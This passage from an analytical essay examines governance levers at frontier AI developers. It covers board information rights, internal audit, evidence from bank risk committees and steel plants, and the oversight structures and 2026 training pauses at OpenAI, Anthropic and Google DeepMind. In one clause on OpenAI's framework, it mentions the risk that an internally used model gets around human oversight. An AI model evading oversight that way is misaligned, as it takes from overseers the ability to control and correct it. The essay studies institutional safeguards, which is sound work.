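These rights have drawbacks. Every director who receives detailed results from a biological test is another person who could leak them, and some directors have ties to competitors. Managers who expect the board to read everything may write less down. The chief executive may also become less willing to share his doubts, the problem Adams and Ferreira describe. In the numerical example above, the right to information fully replaced what he would have told the board. In practice it wouldn't, because directors who can see documents and talk to staff still can't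 learn about a worry he has never mentioned to anyone.

### Internal audit as the board's own source

Directors who meet a few times a year can't compare every approval with every release. An internal audit unit could do this for them. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe a unit that would have unrestricted access to the company's information. Its head would propose an audit plan for the board to approve.

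The auditors could check three kinds of controls.

- **Models:** whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect how a model really behaves, and whether its safeguards reliably block harmful answers.
- **Surrounding systems:** whether the company controls access to unreleased models, protects them from theft and notices misuse.
- **Governance:** whether safety committees, release approvals and the rules for overriding them work as the company intends.

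Audits of models give the most direct evidence about danger, but they need scarce experts, can delay a launch and go out of date quickly as people find new ways round the safeguards. Governance audits are cheaper and their findings last longer. At OpenAI before November 2023, an auditor who compared the safety board's approvals with what Altman had told directors could have found the discrepancy that Toner found, without knowing much about how GPT-4 worked.

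Gomez and colleagues divide the information that auditors might see into four types. Structural information includes policies and organisation charts, and procedural information includes internal reports and descriptions of controls. Operational information comes from staff interviews, incident records and internal tests, and technical information comes from code, logs and model evaluations. An auditor can learn what the company says it does from the first two types, but she usually needs the other two, which are the most sensitive, to find out whether people do it. The paper's options for limiting the security risk include tiers of access, a secure "clean room" for examining material, and time limits on access.

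Outside auditors are likely to be more independent than a company's own staff, who have more to fear from its managers. But bringing in outsiders exposes more secrets, and staff are easier to trust with them. A compromise is to employ a head of audit and hire outside specialists as needed, so that the most sensitive material can stay with staff while outsiders add expertise and credibility.

Yearly audits may also be too infrequent. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at about 110 days, so a company could release three models between audits. They discuss quarterly and continuous audits as alternatives, but these take more of the safety team's time. A company could audit its governance once a year and examine the tests more often, particularly when a new model is much more capable than the last.

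The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for assessing whether they manage the most serious risks adequately, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Companies can choose who does the assessment, so they can comply without creating an internal audit unit. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that independent checks at AI developers went much beyond particular models and security certificates to cover the company's governance as a whole.

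Internal audit is standard at listed companies and banks, but the paper on its use in AI companies studies design choices and doesn't test whether it makes those companies safer. The experiments with auditors described earlier also give some reason for caution, since auditors sometimes softened their advice when it went to directors. Staff may also withhold information from auditors if they think everything they say will reach the board with their names attached.

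An audit unit would not have kept OpenAI's employees from threatening to leave in 2023, but it might have given the directors a documented case months earlier, when they could still have asked Altman to correct specific problems without dismissing him. For that to work, the board would have to appoint the head of audit and set her budget itself. If the chief executive could replace her or cut her staff, the directors would again depend on him for information.

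## What happened when one reform was adopted, and when many were

Some other laws have made many organisations adopt the same reform at once, as the American rules on independent directors did. This gives clearer evidence than reforms that companies choose for themselves. In 1991, for example, Oregon made safety and health committees compulsory in workplaces.

### Safety committees in Oregon

These committees give employees a role in workplace safety. Academics and businesspeople have long argued about whether such committees replace trade unions or add to what unions do. It was already fairly clear that government safety rules have more force in unionized workplaces.

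Enforcement rose considerably in union workplaces and only slightly in others, according to a comparison of inspection records from the two years before and after the change. The committees therefore added more where there was a union, which satisfies the four-number test for complements, and were nearly a hollow reform where there was none.

One possible reason is that an employee who reports a hazard needs some protection from her manager, and a union can provide it. Unions can also tell employees what the law requires, so it isn't clear which part of their work mattered. The records measure enforcement, not injuries, so they don't show that union workplaces became safer. Unions also weren't assigned at random. If union workplaces tended to be larger, for example, the committees may have worked better because of the size of the workplace.

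### Risk officers and new derivatives

A reform can also have an effect that its supporters didn't want. In the early 2000s, after a series of scandals, the US government introduced new rules to limit risk-taking, and many banks responded by appointing a chief risk officer, an executive who manages risk across the whole bank. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, try to explain why banks then greatly increased their holdings of new and complex derivatives. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the chance that a borrower defaults.

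The study covered the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked at the time, banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds of derivatives, but no more likely to use older and safer kinds. JP Morgan promoted a chief risk officer in 2002, and by 2008 its credit derivatives had grown more than twentyfold, according to the university's figures.

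Pernell and her colleagues propose two mechanisms. The first is that the officers had their own agenda. Risk managers had lost influence during the boom of the 1990s, when few people feared a crash, and they tried to regain it by promising to maximise "risk-adjusted returns", meaning profit relative to the risk taken. The new derivatives looked like a good way to do that. Pernell and her colleagues call the second mechanism organisational licensing, in which managers on the trading desks policed their own risks less because the bank now had an executive to do it. Sagan feared similar shirking among guards at nuclear plants.

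These two problems need different remedies. If trading managers have relaxed, a more powerful risk officer with more staff might restrain them. But if the officer himself favours the derivatives, giving him more power, a protected budget and a secure job will probably make things worse. The same could happen at an AI developer whose head of safety sees her job mainly as finding an acceptable way to launch on time.

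The causation may also run the other way, since a bank that planned to trade more derivatives had good reason to hire an executive who understood them. Canada is also hard to explain, because many of its banks appointed chief risk officers before the 2008 financial crisis but had much less trouble with derivatives. Pernell has suggested that the Canadian officers may have had different aims, or that chief executives and investors controlled them better.

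### Stronger controls or more cautious banks?

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about risk officers. They studied the 74 largest listed bank holding companies in the US, which held 78% of the banking system's assets, and rated the strength of each one's risk controls with an index. The index covered whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered the banking experience of the directors who oversaw risk and how often their committee met.

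Banks with a high index in 2006 had a smaller share of bad loans during the crisis, held fewer of the mortgage-backed securities that caused much of the trouble, and traded fewer derivatives. Ellul and Yerramilli then followed the banks from 2000 to 2008. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk (roughly, how much its shares lost on the market's worst days) was 0.62 standard deviations lower the next year.

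This second result comes from comparing each bank with itself at other times, so a permanent difference between cautious and reckless banks can't explain it. But a change within a bank still could, since leaders who become more cautious may both take fewer risks and pay the risk officer more. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by using each bank's situation at least three years earlier to predict its index, and the result held. This test works only if those earlier conditions don't affect the bank's present risk in any other way.

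Even if stronger controls did reduce risk, the index can't show whether they depended on each other. It adds several features together, so a high score could go with lower risk either because each feature helps a little by itself or because the features reinforce each other. The study is encouraging for people who want stronger oversight, but it does little to help them decide whether to demand everything at once.

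Other researchers have looked at individual features. Ellul and Yerramilli cite work by Benjamin Keys and colleagues, who found that mortgages were less likely to default if the lender's risk manager received a large share of the total paid to its top executives. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) mentions a study of bank shares in 2007 and 2008 by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid. They found that shares did better if the bank's chief risk officer reported to the board, but that having a risk committee made no difference. This is some evidence that an independent reporting line can help without a full set of reforms, although the banks had chosen their own reporting lines, and a share price is a rough guide to safety.

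The favourable findings are hard to reconcile with those of Pernell and her colleagues, because both concern powerful risk officers at large American banks in roughly the same years. Differences in samples and measures may fully explain the conflict. Or perhaps a bank follows its risk officer's aims more closely when the officer has more power, and those aims varied.

### When Congress required risk committees

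After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and regulators required those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. The committee needed an independent chair and at least one member with experience of managing risk, and it had to meet at least once a quarter. The officer had to report to both the committee and the chief executive. On paper, these rules already combined board oversight, some expertise and a second reporting line.

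Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared banks that had no such committee or officer when the law passed with banks that already had one. The rest of the Act applied to both groups, so it should have affected them in much the same way. They measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day. After the law passed, risk fell in both groups, but it fell no more in the banks that had to change than in those that didn't. They also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it, and again found no effect from the committees.

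The samples were small. The economists compared 14 banks that had to add a committee with 38 that already had one. For risk officers, they compared four banks with 19. The estimate for officers was a 23% *increase* in risk relative to the typical bank, but four banks are too few to support a firm conclusion.

The economists later extended the data to 2018 and ran 120 versions of the analysis. In their summary of the results, *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), they report that the committee or officer significantly reduced risk in 3% of the versions, significantly increased it in 14%, and had no significant effect in the other 83%. Chance alone would probably produce a few significant results in 120 versions.

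The reforms may have had no real effect, either because banks treated them as a nuisance or because the people they appointed weren't good enough to catch serious problems. But Balasubramanyan and colleagues also suggest that some banks may have discovered they were taking too little risk and taken more, while others cut back. In that case the committees would have influenced decisions without lowering average risk.

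Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, also found no reduction in risk at banks that adopted a committee because of the Act. Large banks that set one up before 2010, when no law required it, had smaller losses on their worst days afterward, but their share prices varied more overall and their returns were lower. The benefits were clearest when the committee had expertise. Bad loans were lower by 0.25% of assets when half the members had a background in risk or finance than when none did. In 2006, bad loans at banks with a committee averaged 0.5% of assets.

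Among the banks that acted only after the law, those with more expertise on their committees tended to have higher loan losses, so adding experts to a compulsory committee may not be enough.

Stulz and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that some banks don't need a risk committee. A bank that mainly lends to households and small firms can follow its risks through its ordinary accounts, which the audit committee already checks. But a bank that trades derivatives relies on forecasts of possible losses, and directors need time and specialist knowledge to judge them. In 2006 the larger and more complex banks were more likely to have a committee. The law may therefore have done little because it mostly affected the banks with the least to gain from a committee, rather than because those banks lacked some other reform.

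If that is right, the failure of the compulsory committees is weaker evidence against similar reforms at frontier AI developers, whose risks are hard to follow through ordinary accounts. But voluntary committees also have a mixed record. In 2006, 24 of 61 large banks had a risk committee, and Stulz and colleagues found no sign that these banks came through the crisis better than the rest. More expertise on the committee did not help during the crisis either.

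They also interviewed the chairs of risk committees at 14 banks in 2017. The chairs said they got information from the chief risk officer without going through the chief executive, which suggests that the committees weren't simply approving whatever management proposed. When asked how often they disagreed with management about risk policy, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5, their answers averaged 1.7. This low figure doesn't show whether the committees had any influence, because management may have avoided proposing policies it expected them to oppose. The chairs also have an interest in describing their own committees as active.

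The chairs said regulatory matters took up a little over half of their meeting time. Some of this work was presumably useful, but Stulz and colleagues conclude that compulsory tasks limited how much the committees could monitor other risks. An AI law could have the same effect if it required directors to approve so many reports that they had little time to ask about the next model.

### Whole systems on steel finishing lines

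The best-known evidence that practices work in combination comes from factories. *The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity* (Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi, 1997) studied 36 steel finishing lines owned by 17 companies. The lines all carried out the same process, which made it easier to separate the effect of how managers treated workers from the effects of different products and machinery. The researchers visited the plants and collected detailed records of productivity, technology and working practices over time.

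Lines at one extreme used a traditional system, in which workers had narrowly defined jobs, strict work rules, close supervision and an hourly wage. On lines at the other extreme, workers belonged to teams, trained for several jobs and moved between them. They had secure employment, and much of their pay depended on results.

Production lines with the full system of new practices were substantially more productive than traditional ones. In the 1995 working paper version of their study, Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi reported that adopting a single new practice alone had no effect on productivity. In a 2009 research summary for the NBER Reporter, Shaw put the productivity gain in integrated steel mills at 10% when companies introduced incentive pay along with a set of complementary practices.

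A comparison of whole systems can't establish complementarity by itself. If five practices each independently raised productivity by 2%, a line with all five would still be about 10% more productive than a line with none. But in this study the single practices appeared to add nothing, so their separate effects can't easily explain the gain from the whole system. This is one of the few studies that supports the strong claim that reforms are worth almost nothing alone, as well as the weaker claim that they reinforce each other.

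Caution is still needed because the new practices tended to arrive in clusters. This left less evidence about what any one of them did alone, and a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. It also needs explaining why only some lines had the innovative system if it was so much better. Ichniowski and Shaw (1995) argue that the lines were so similar that they should all have gained about as much, so the main difference must have been how hard it was to change. That includes finding out about the new practices and overcoming resistance from managers and workers used to the old ones. The youngest plants were considerably more likely to have the new practices.

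This makes the productivity result more believable, because it suggests that the lines differed more in their history than in the skill of their managers. It doesn't remove all doubt, since a young plant may also have hired different people. It also suggests that AI developers can adopt a bundle of reforms more easily before managers and staff get used to working without it.

### A review of 73 studies

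Ennen and Richter (2009), in *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, checked whether the steel result was typical. They searched 80 leading journals from 1988 to 2008 and selected 73 empirical studies of complementarity in organisations. Of these, 44 tested how a few specific elements interacted, such as a type of pay and a type of training, and the other 29 compared whole systems.

The results of the 44 studies were mixed, especially for policies, practices, structures and processes. Resources, such as knowledge and technology, were more likely to complement something else. Most of the 29 studies of whole systems found that organisations with the full system outperformed others.

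Ennen and Richter conclude that complementarity belongs to whole systems, so a study of two or three elements can easily miss it. In the clothing chain described earlier, for example, frequent ordering and frequent delivery reinforced each other only if the shops could track their sales. But the 29 studies may also agree because their test was easier to pass. A company with every element of a system may do better because each element helps separately, or because the company is better in other ways, even if the elements don't interact.

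Among safety levers, a veto and a reporting line are practices, meaning rules about who decides and who hears what, while a protected budget is a resource that provides people and computing power. So the review gives somewhat more support to combining a veto with a budget than to combining two practices. The support is loose, because nearly all the studies were of firms and they typically measured things like productivity, not safety.

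None of the 73 studies was an experiment. Almost all compared organisations at one point in time instead of following them as they adopted practices, which makes it especially hard to tell what caused the better performance.

### How good management can look like complementarity

Athey and Stern (1998) examine this problem in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complementarity in Organizational Design*. A company chooses its practices for reasons that researchers usually can't see, and some of those reasons also affect its performance. For example, a capable chief executive may introduce several good practices and also run the rest of the business well. A researcher may then credit the combination of practices with results that came from the chief executive.

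Suppose practices A and B each add 1 to a firm's performance and don't interact, and good management adds 5 whatever practices the firm has. The table shows what a researcher who can't observe management quality would find.

| Which firms are well run | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Result of the four-number test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Only those with both practices | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
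| All those with at least one practice | 0 | 6 | 6 | 7 | −5 |

If only the firms with both practices are well run, the practices look like strong complements. A researcher sees a gain of 1 from either practice alone and 7 from both, and may conclude that single reforms achieve little. If every firm with at least one practice is well run, they look like strong substitutes, because the first seems to add 6 and the second only 1. Hidden differences in management can therefore mislead researchers in either direction, but overstating complementarity is the greater worry for studies of bundles.

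Klein (2007) explains in *Athey on Organizational Complementarities* that when practices come in clusters, it is difficult to estimate what any one of them adds.

Athey and Stern's remedy is to find something that affects whether a firm adopts one practice but doesn't otherwise affect its performance. Economists call this an instrument, and a researcher needs a separate one for each practice. Suppose a law required a veto at some companies and an unrelated grant paid for testers at some, so that some companies got both, some got only one and some got neither. The researcher could then compare all four combinations without relying on the companies' own choices. Athey and Stern's method estimates firms' choices of practices and the effects of those practices on performance together, but their paper doesn't apply it to data.

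The Dodd-Frank Act required some banks to have risk committees, which gave economists something close to an instrumental variable for studying the committees' effects, although only a few banks had to change. Frontier AI developers would be harder to study this way, because only a dozen companies had a frontier safety policy at the end of 2025 and nobody is likely to assign vetoes and budgets to them at random.

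Smaller experiments are possible. The study of internal auditors by Hoos and colleagues, described earlier, varied two practices at once in an invented case, so differences in quality between real companies couldn't distort the result. An AI developer could similarly ask safety staff to review the same invented test results, while varying what they are told about whom they report to and whether they are protected from dismissal. People may respond differently to a described company than they would if their own jobs were at stake.

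In *Insider Econometrics* (2009), Ichniowski and Shaw point out that a randomized experiment, even in real firms, measures the average effect across all the firms in it, while in ordinary life the firms that adopt a practice are usually those that expect to gain most from it. If half of firms would gain 10 from a practice and half would gain 2, an experiment would show an average gain of 6, though no firm would gain that amount. Their argument also applies to the bank committees. The banks that adopted one voluntarily may have been those with most to gain, so the effect of forcing other banks to adopt one is weak evidence of the effect on the volunteers.

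### Can the theory fail?

Critics of the bundle claim can object that no result could refute it. If a veto changes nothing, the claim's supporters can blame the lack of a protected budget. If the company then protects the budget and still nothing changes, they can blame the reporting line, and after that the culture. A company always lacks something, so supporters can always explain a failure this way.

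Much of this is true. Ennen and Richter write that the theory hardly predicts when complementarities will emerge. They also say that when a study fails to find an expected complementarity, researchers may not yet understand all the factors at work. That may be so in a particular case, but someone who always reasons this way will never count a failed test against the theory. The explanations for Canada's banks have the same weakness, since Pernell offered them after seeing that the banks had avoided the trouble.

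But claims about particular practices can fail, and many have. In the 44 studies with mixed results, researchers looked for specific interactions and often did not find them. The Oregon and steel data could also have contradicted the claim that the practices were complements. In Oregon, the committees could have mattered most where there was no union, which would have supported the view that they replace unions. The steel study could have found that single practices worked well by themselves.

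Critics can also identify the missing complement in advance. In 1990, the General Accounting Office called for central funding of NASA's safety offices, thirteen years before the Columbia investigators described much the same weakness. This doesn't prove that central funding would have prevented the Columbia accident.

Supporters of a bundle at an AI developer could do the same before the company adopts its first lever. They would need to say which lever will do little, what it lacks, and how much will change once the company supplies it. Suppose an outside assessor keeps a list of serious hazards in the company's models, and counts the share that the company finds and deals with before release. Supporters might predict the following:

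| Levers in place | Predicted change in the share of hazards dealt with |
|---|---|
| Veto alone | Less than 5 percentage points |
| Protected budget alone | Less than 10 percentage points |
| Both | At least 30 percentage points |

If all three predictions came true, the four-number test would give more than 15 percentage points. If the veto alone raised the share by 20 points, it wouldn't be a hollow reform, whatever happened when the budget was added. If the veto and budget together raised it by only 8 points, the budget wasn't what the veto lacked, or at least wasn't enough. Supporters could then suggest that the veto holder also needs protection from removal, but they should count the first prediction as a failure and test the new one at another company.

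The assessor would have to compile the list of hazards independently, because a safety team with more money will find more hazards and could look worse as a result. The share should also include hazards that managers fix before anyone uses the veto. Even then, one company's results could reflect a new chief executive or bad press, so several companies would need to adopt the levers in different orders. With so few developers, the evidence would build up slowly.

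A similar objection applies to people who favour adding reforms one at a time. If a new reform has no visible effect, they can say it is a backup that will matter when something else fails. They could make that claim testable by naming the failure the reform is meant to catch and letting an assessor stage one. For example, the assessor could withhold a test result from the board and see whether the board learns of it through the whistleblower channel.

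## Combinations of levers at AI developers and in law

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each already have several safety levers, in rather different combinations. The table compares who can stop a release at each company and what that person or body has to rely on. "Unknown" means only that the point is undocumented, since a company may have arrangements it hasn't made public.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
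|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release | Management; the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit that controls the company | Management; the board. In some cases the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve | Internal councils, for models that reach a critical capability level |
| Who appoints and can remove them | The nonprofit's board; grounds for removal unknown | The Trust elects and removes a majority of directors; trustees elect new trustees | Unknown |
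| What information they are entitled to | Regular reports on tests and on monitoring after release; direct access to staff unknown | Regular briefings for the Trust; access to raw test results unknown | Unknown |
| Who sets their budget | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The last row matters because NASA's safety offices depended for decades on money from the programmes they checked. Without published budgets, outsiders can't tell whether any of these bodies could pay for its own tests if management refused, though their funding may be secure.

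The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* allows general release of a model that has reached a critical capability level only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" finds the case for its safety adequate. This approval rule puts the burden on the people who want to launch. The framework mentions councils such as the AGI Safety Council, but these are internal to the company. If the executives who want a launch also choose the councils' members, the rule may restrain them very little. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, so other shareholders couldn't force a stop either.

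### OpenAI's committee

OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit, and its nonprofit kept control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, allowed the change on certain conditions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors how OpenAI keeps to these agreements, describes several of them in its September review:

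- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- When the company makes safety and security decisions, it must consider only its mission.
- The nonprofit oversees those decisions through its Safety and Security Committee, which can require the company to reduce risks.

Under the terms the attorneys general published, the committee can halt a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board. He is not on the company's board but may attend its meetings as an observer.

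The committee already had some of these powers. In 2024 OpenAI gave it authority to delay a release and promised it regular reports on technical assessments. The attorneys general made that authority harder to take away. OpenAI could have withdrawn a promise in a blog post at any time, but it would have to answer to two state governments if it broke these agreements.

The rule about the mission also makes the veto easier to use. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance investors' interests against the public purpose, so an executive can object that a long delay costs investors too much. At OpenAI this objection should not count in a safety decision. It could still influence directors informally, since they know the company needs investors' money, but a committee that wanted to stop a launch wouldn't have to justify the cost to investors.

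On paper, OpenAI has combined a veto, an appointing body outside the company and some information rights. This is the most complete combination of the three, and each part has some support from the others. A committee that could stop releases but that the chief executive could dismiss at will would be in the same position as the frightened veto holder described at the beginning.

These parts overlap, though. When the restructuring took effect, Altman and all the nonprofit's other directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The nonprofit's power to dismiss the company's directors gives limited protection if the two boards are mostly the same people, who are likely to make the same mistakes on both. The nonprofit's independence therefore depends mostly on Kolter and on anyone who joins its board without joining the company's.

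The committee also gets much of its information from the managers it oversees. It is unknown whether the committee has its own technical staff, who could read the test results and talk to the testers.

The process may also not cover every model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its procedures for catastrophic risk to models deployed externally and "in some cases" to internal use, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. The committee's powers may extend beyond the framework, but if staff don't have to assess a model that only employees use, the committee may have nothing to read about it.

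Not For Private Gain, which campaigned over the restructuring and isn't neutral, says in its review what OpenAI should include in a forthcoming report so that the public and the attorneys general can better judge its progress. The request is still fair, because none of the conditions by itself lets an outsider see whether the committee has ever changed a decision.

OpenAI may soon have to disclose more. It submitted a draft registration statement to the US securities regulator in June 2026 (Wehner 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). The filing was confidential, so it didn't reveal how the nonprofit's powers would work alongside public shareholders. OpenAI had not then settled on a date for listing, but AP's *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* reported that OpenAI planned to list in 2027.

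### Anthropic's Trust and its founders

Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, ahead of selling shares to the public. It describes two groups with power over the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder has one vote on how to use that share, and a revised prospectus in November kept the arrangement.

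Public investors therefore can't force Anthropic to launch a model by voting out its directors. This removes one source of pressure on safety decisions, but it also means investors can't force management to be more careful. Making management more careful is up to the board and, ultimately, the Trust.

The Trust has no general right to stop a release and, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. If management and the board both wanted to launch a dangerous model, the trustees would have to agree to act, install new directors in time, and rely on those directors to order a stop. In the five-step model, this replaces one decision with three steps. If every step has a 0.9 chance of success, the chance of stopping a dangerous release falls from 0.59 to 0.48. If the chance of installing new directors before the launch is only 0.3, the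 overall chance falls to 0.16.

These invented numbers leave out the threat of replacement, which gives directors a reason to take the trustees' worries seriously long before the trustees replace anyone. The Trust is probably better suited to slow disagreements about the company's direction than to disputes over a launch that is days away.

Even the right to elect most of a board doesn't guarantee a majority of votes, because seats can be left vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, described the company's seven-seat board on 7 October, before the listing. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, investors had elected one director, and the Trust had filled three of its four seats. If the Trust's three directors had voted against the other three, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would have broken the tie. With a fourth Trust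 director voting alongside the other three, he would have lost by four votes to three.

In the registration statement, the company promises the Trust a majority of the "authorized" members, so a vacancy could cause a similar problem after the listing. This is easy to fix, because the Trust could fill vacancies quickly or the company could remove the chief executive's casting vote on safety matters.

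Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that its two members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust elected both, so no founder sits on the committee. If the committee receives raw test results and can delay a launch, it could do much of what the Trust can't do quickly, but whether it has either power is unknown.

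The nominating committee is less independent. Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because one holder controls the election of most directors, and this exempts it from some ordinary requirements. It has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating and corporate governance committee. The Trust keeps its vote, but an executive could gain some influence over which candidates the board considers.

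Another limit on the Trust is that the founders and employees together can overrule it, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Non-founder employees will hold a class of shares that votes only on certain matters. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff defeated their board by threatening to leave, and Anthropic has given its staff something like a formal share of that power.

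It isn't obvious whether this makes the company safer. Employees often own ordinary shares, so a delay may cost them money, and many of them admire the founders. But many also joined Anthropic because they worry about AI. If the founders wanted to remove a Trust that was blocking a dangerous launch, they would have to persuade the employees first. The trustees therefore have some protection as long as they keep the support of either the founders or the employees.

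The balance would change if the founders left. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' and employees' special shares disappear. The Trust would then face much less organised opposition. The board would also divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, which makes it harder for a hostile buyer to replace them all at once.

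Much about the trustees is unknown because the agreement that governs the Trust isn't public. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Their terms offer little security compared with the 14 years of a Federal Reserve governor, but it matters a great deal that fellow trustees, not managers, decide whether someone stays. loops supposes that a large majority of shareholders could dissolve the Trust, but this can't be confirmed without the agreement.

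The trustees are distinguished people from other fields. When Anthropic announced the appointment of the economist Ben Bernanke, it listed him alongside Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose experience covers global health, national security and law. The physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Mowshowitz complains that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Evidence from banks gives this criticism some support, since directors with relevant expertise were associated with fewer bad loans at banks that chose to have a risk committee. But generalists can do the job if they have good advisers who don't depend on management, so a small budget for technical advice might help the Trust more than another distinguished trustee.

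The Trust can speak in public through Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which ends with a commentary from the trustees. They could use it to disagree with management, and a trustee who stayed silent after a bad decision would have to explain why. But Anthropic publishes the report, and plans only one a year.

Anthropic's directors also work under a looser duty than OpenAI's. They must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its public purpose. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, uses Twitter as an example. Its directors might have thought Elon Musk was the wrong owner, but he offered so much money that they had a duty to shareholders to sell. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered other factors.

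The law lets Anthropic's directors choose safety over profit but doesn't require them to. Experts told Boston 25 News that the company has wide leeway in measuring its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thinks the real test will come when that benefit is expensive. Delaware law widens this leeway because only shareholders with a large enough stake, and not people harmed by a model, can sue over how directors balance profit against that benefit.

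### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this commitment. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical essay on the change, lists its replacements as a roadmap of goals that Anthropic calls nonbinding, regular risk reports, and review by outside experts in certain cases. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), from the news site Semafor, describes a narrower retreat, in which the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

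The essay links the policy's gradual loosening to the company's rising value, and notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion in the month it dropped the pledge. The timing is only weak evidence, because when a company raises money this often, any policy change will probably fall near a funding round. A serious argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, less careful companies may take the lead, and the world may be no safer.

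Whatever the motive, the pledge was weak because the Trust could not block changes to it. Under the version that 3.0 replaced, the board had to approve changes to the policy but only had to consult the Trust. The pledge would therefore bind management only until management persuaded the board to drop it, and a company is most likely to want to drop such a pledge when the pledge would require it to stop. OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team had a similar weakness.

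Legal backing doesn't fully prevent a company from weakening its safety policy. Under California's SB 53, a developer may revise its policy if it publishes the new version and explains the change. Anthropic has a separate document for its legal duties, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it describes alongside its voluntary policy in a July 2026 summary. A rule that management can rewrite in a month may still be useful because the company has to weaken it publicly, but it won't stop a determined management for long.

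The new policy's conditional veto, mentioned earlier, is arguably firmer than the old pledge. The board and the Trust hold it when Anthropic argues that its model adds little to existing risks. The veto covers far fewer cases than the pledge did, but it gives someone outside management the power to refuse. A narrow rule like this may restrain a company more than a sweeping promise that nobody is entitled to enforce. The veto's value depends on who decides whether a case falls under it. If management can avoid the veto by describing its reasons differently, the case may never reach the Trust.

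Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first measure on its own in September, and OpenAI promised to match it. Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that Anthropic will keep the evaluators but won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

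Embedded evaluators could give the Trust the information it seems to need, because they can look at the tests themselves and notice when management's account of them is too optimistic. If they report to the Trust or to the board's safety committee, a body with power over management gets information that management hasn't selected. But if they report only to the executives who invited them, the Trust learns no more than before. It also matters who can end their contracts, since evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism.

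The commitment to embed evaluators does not give them a veto, so Anthropic would be combining better information with the board's existing authority. That could be a large improvement at a company whose directors are willing to act but poorly informed, but if the directors already know about a danger and accept it, the evaluators would change little unless the evaluators could also tell the public.

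### Who decided to stop in 2026

Several decisions to stop or delay, made in the summer and autumn of 2026, are the best evidence so far of how these arrangements work under pressure, though the public accounts leave out many important details.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had critical cyber capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from recent tests and expert assessments (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had crossed the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards during development and before release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported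 that it had also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

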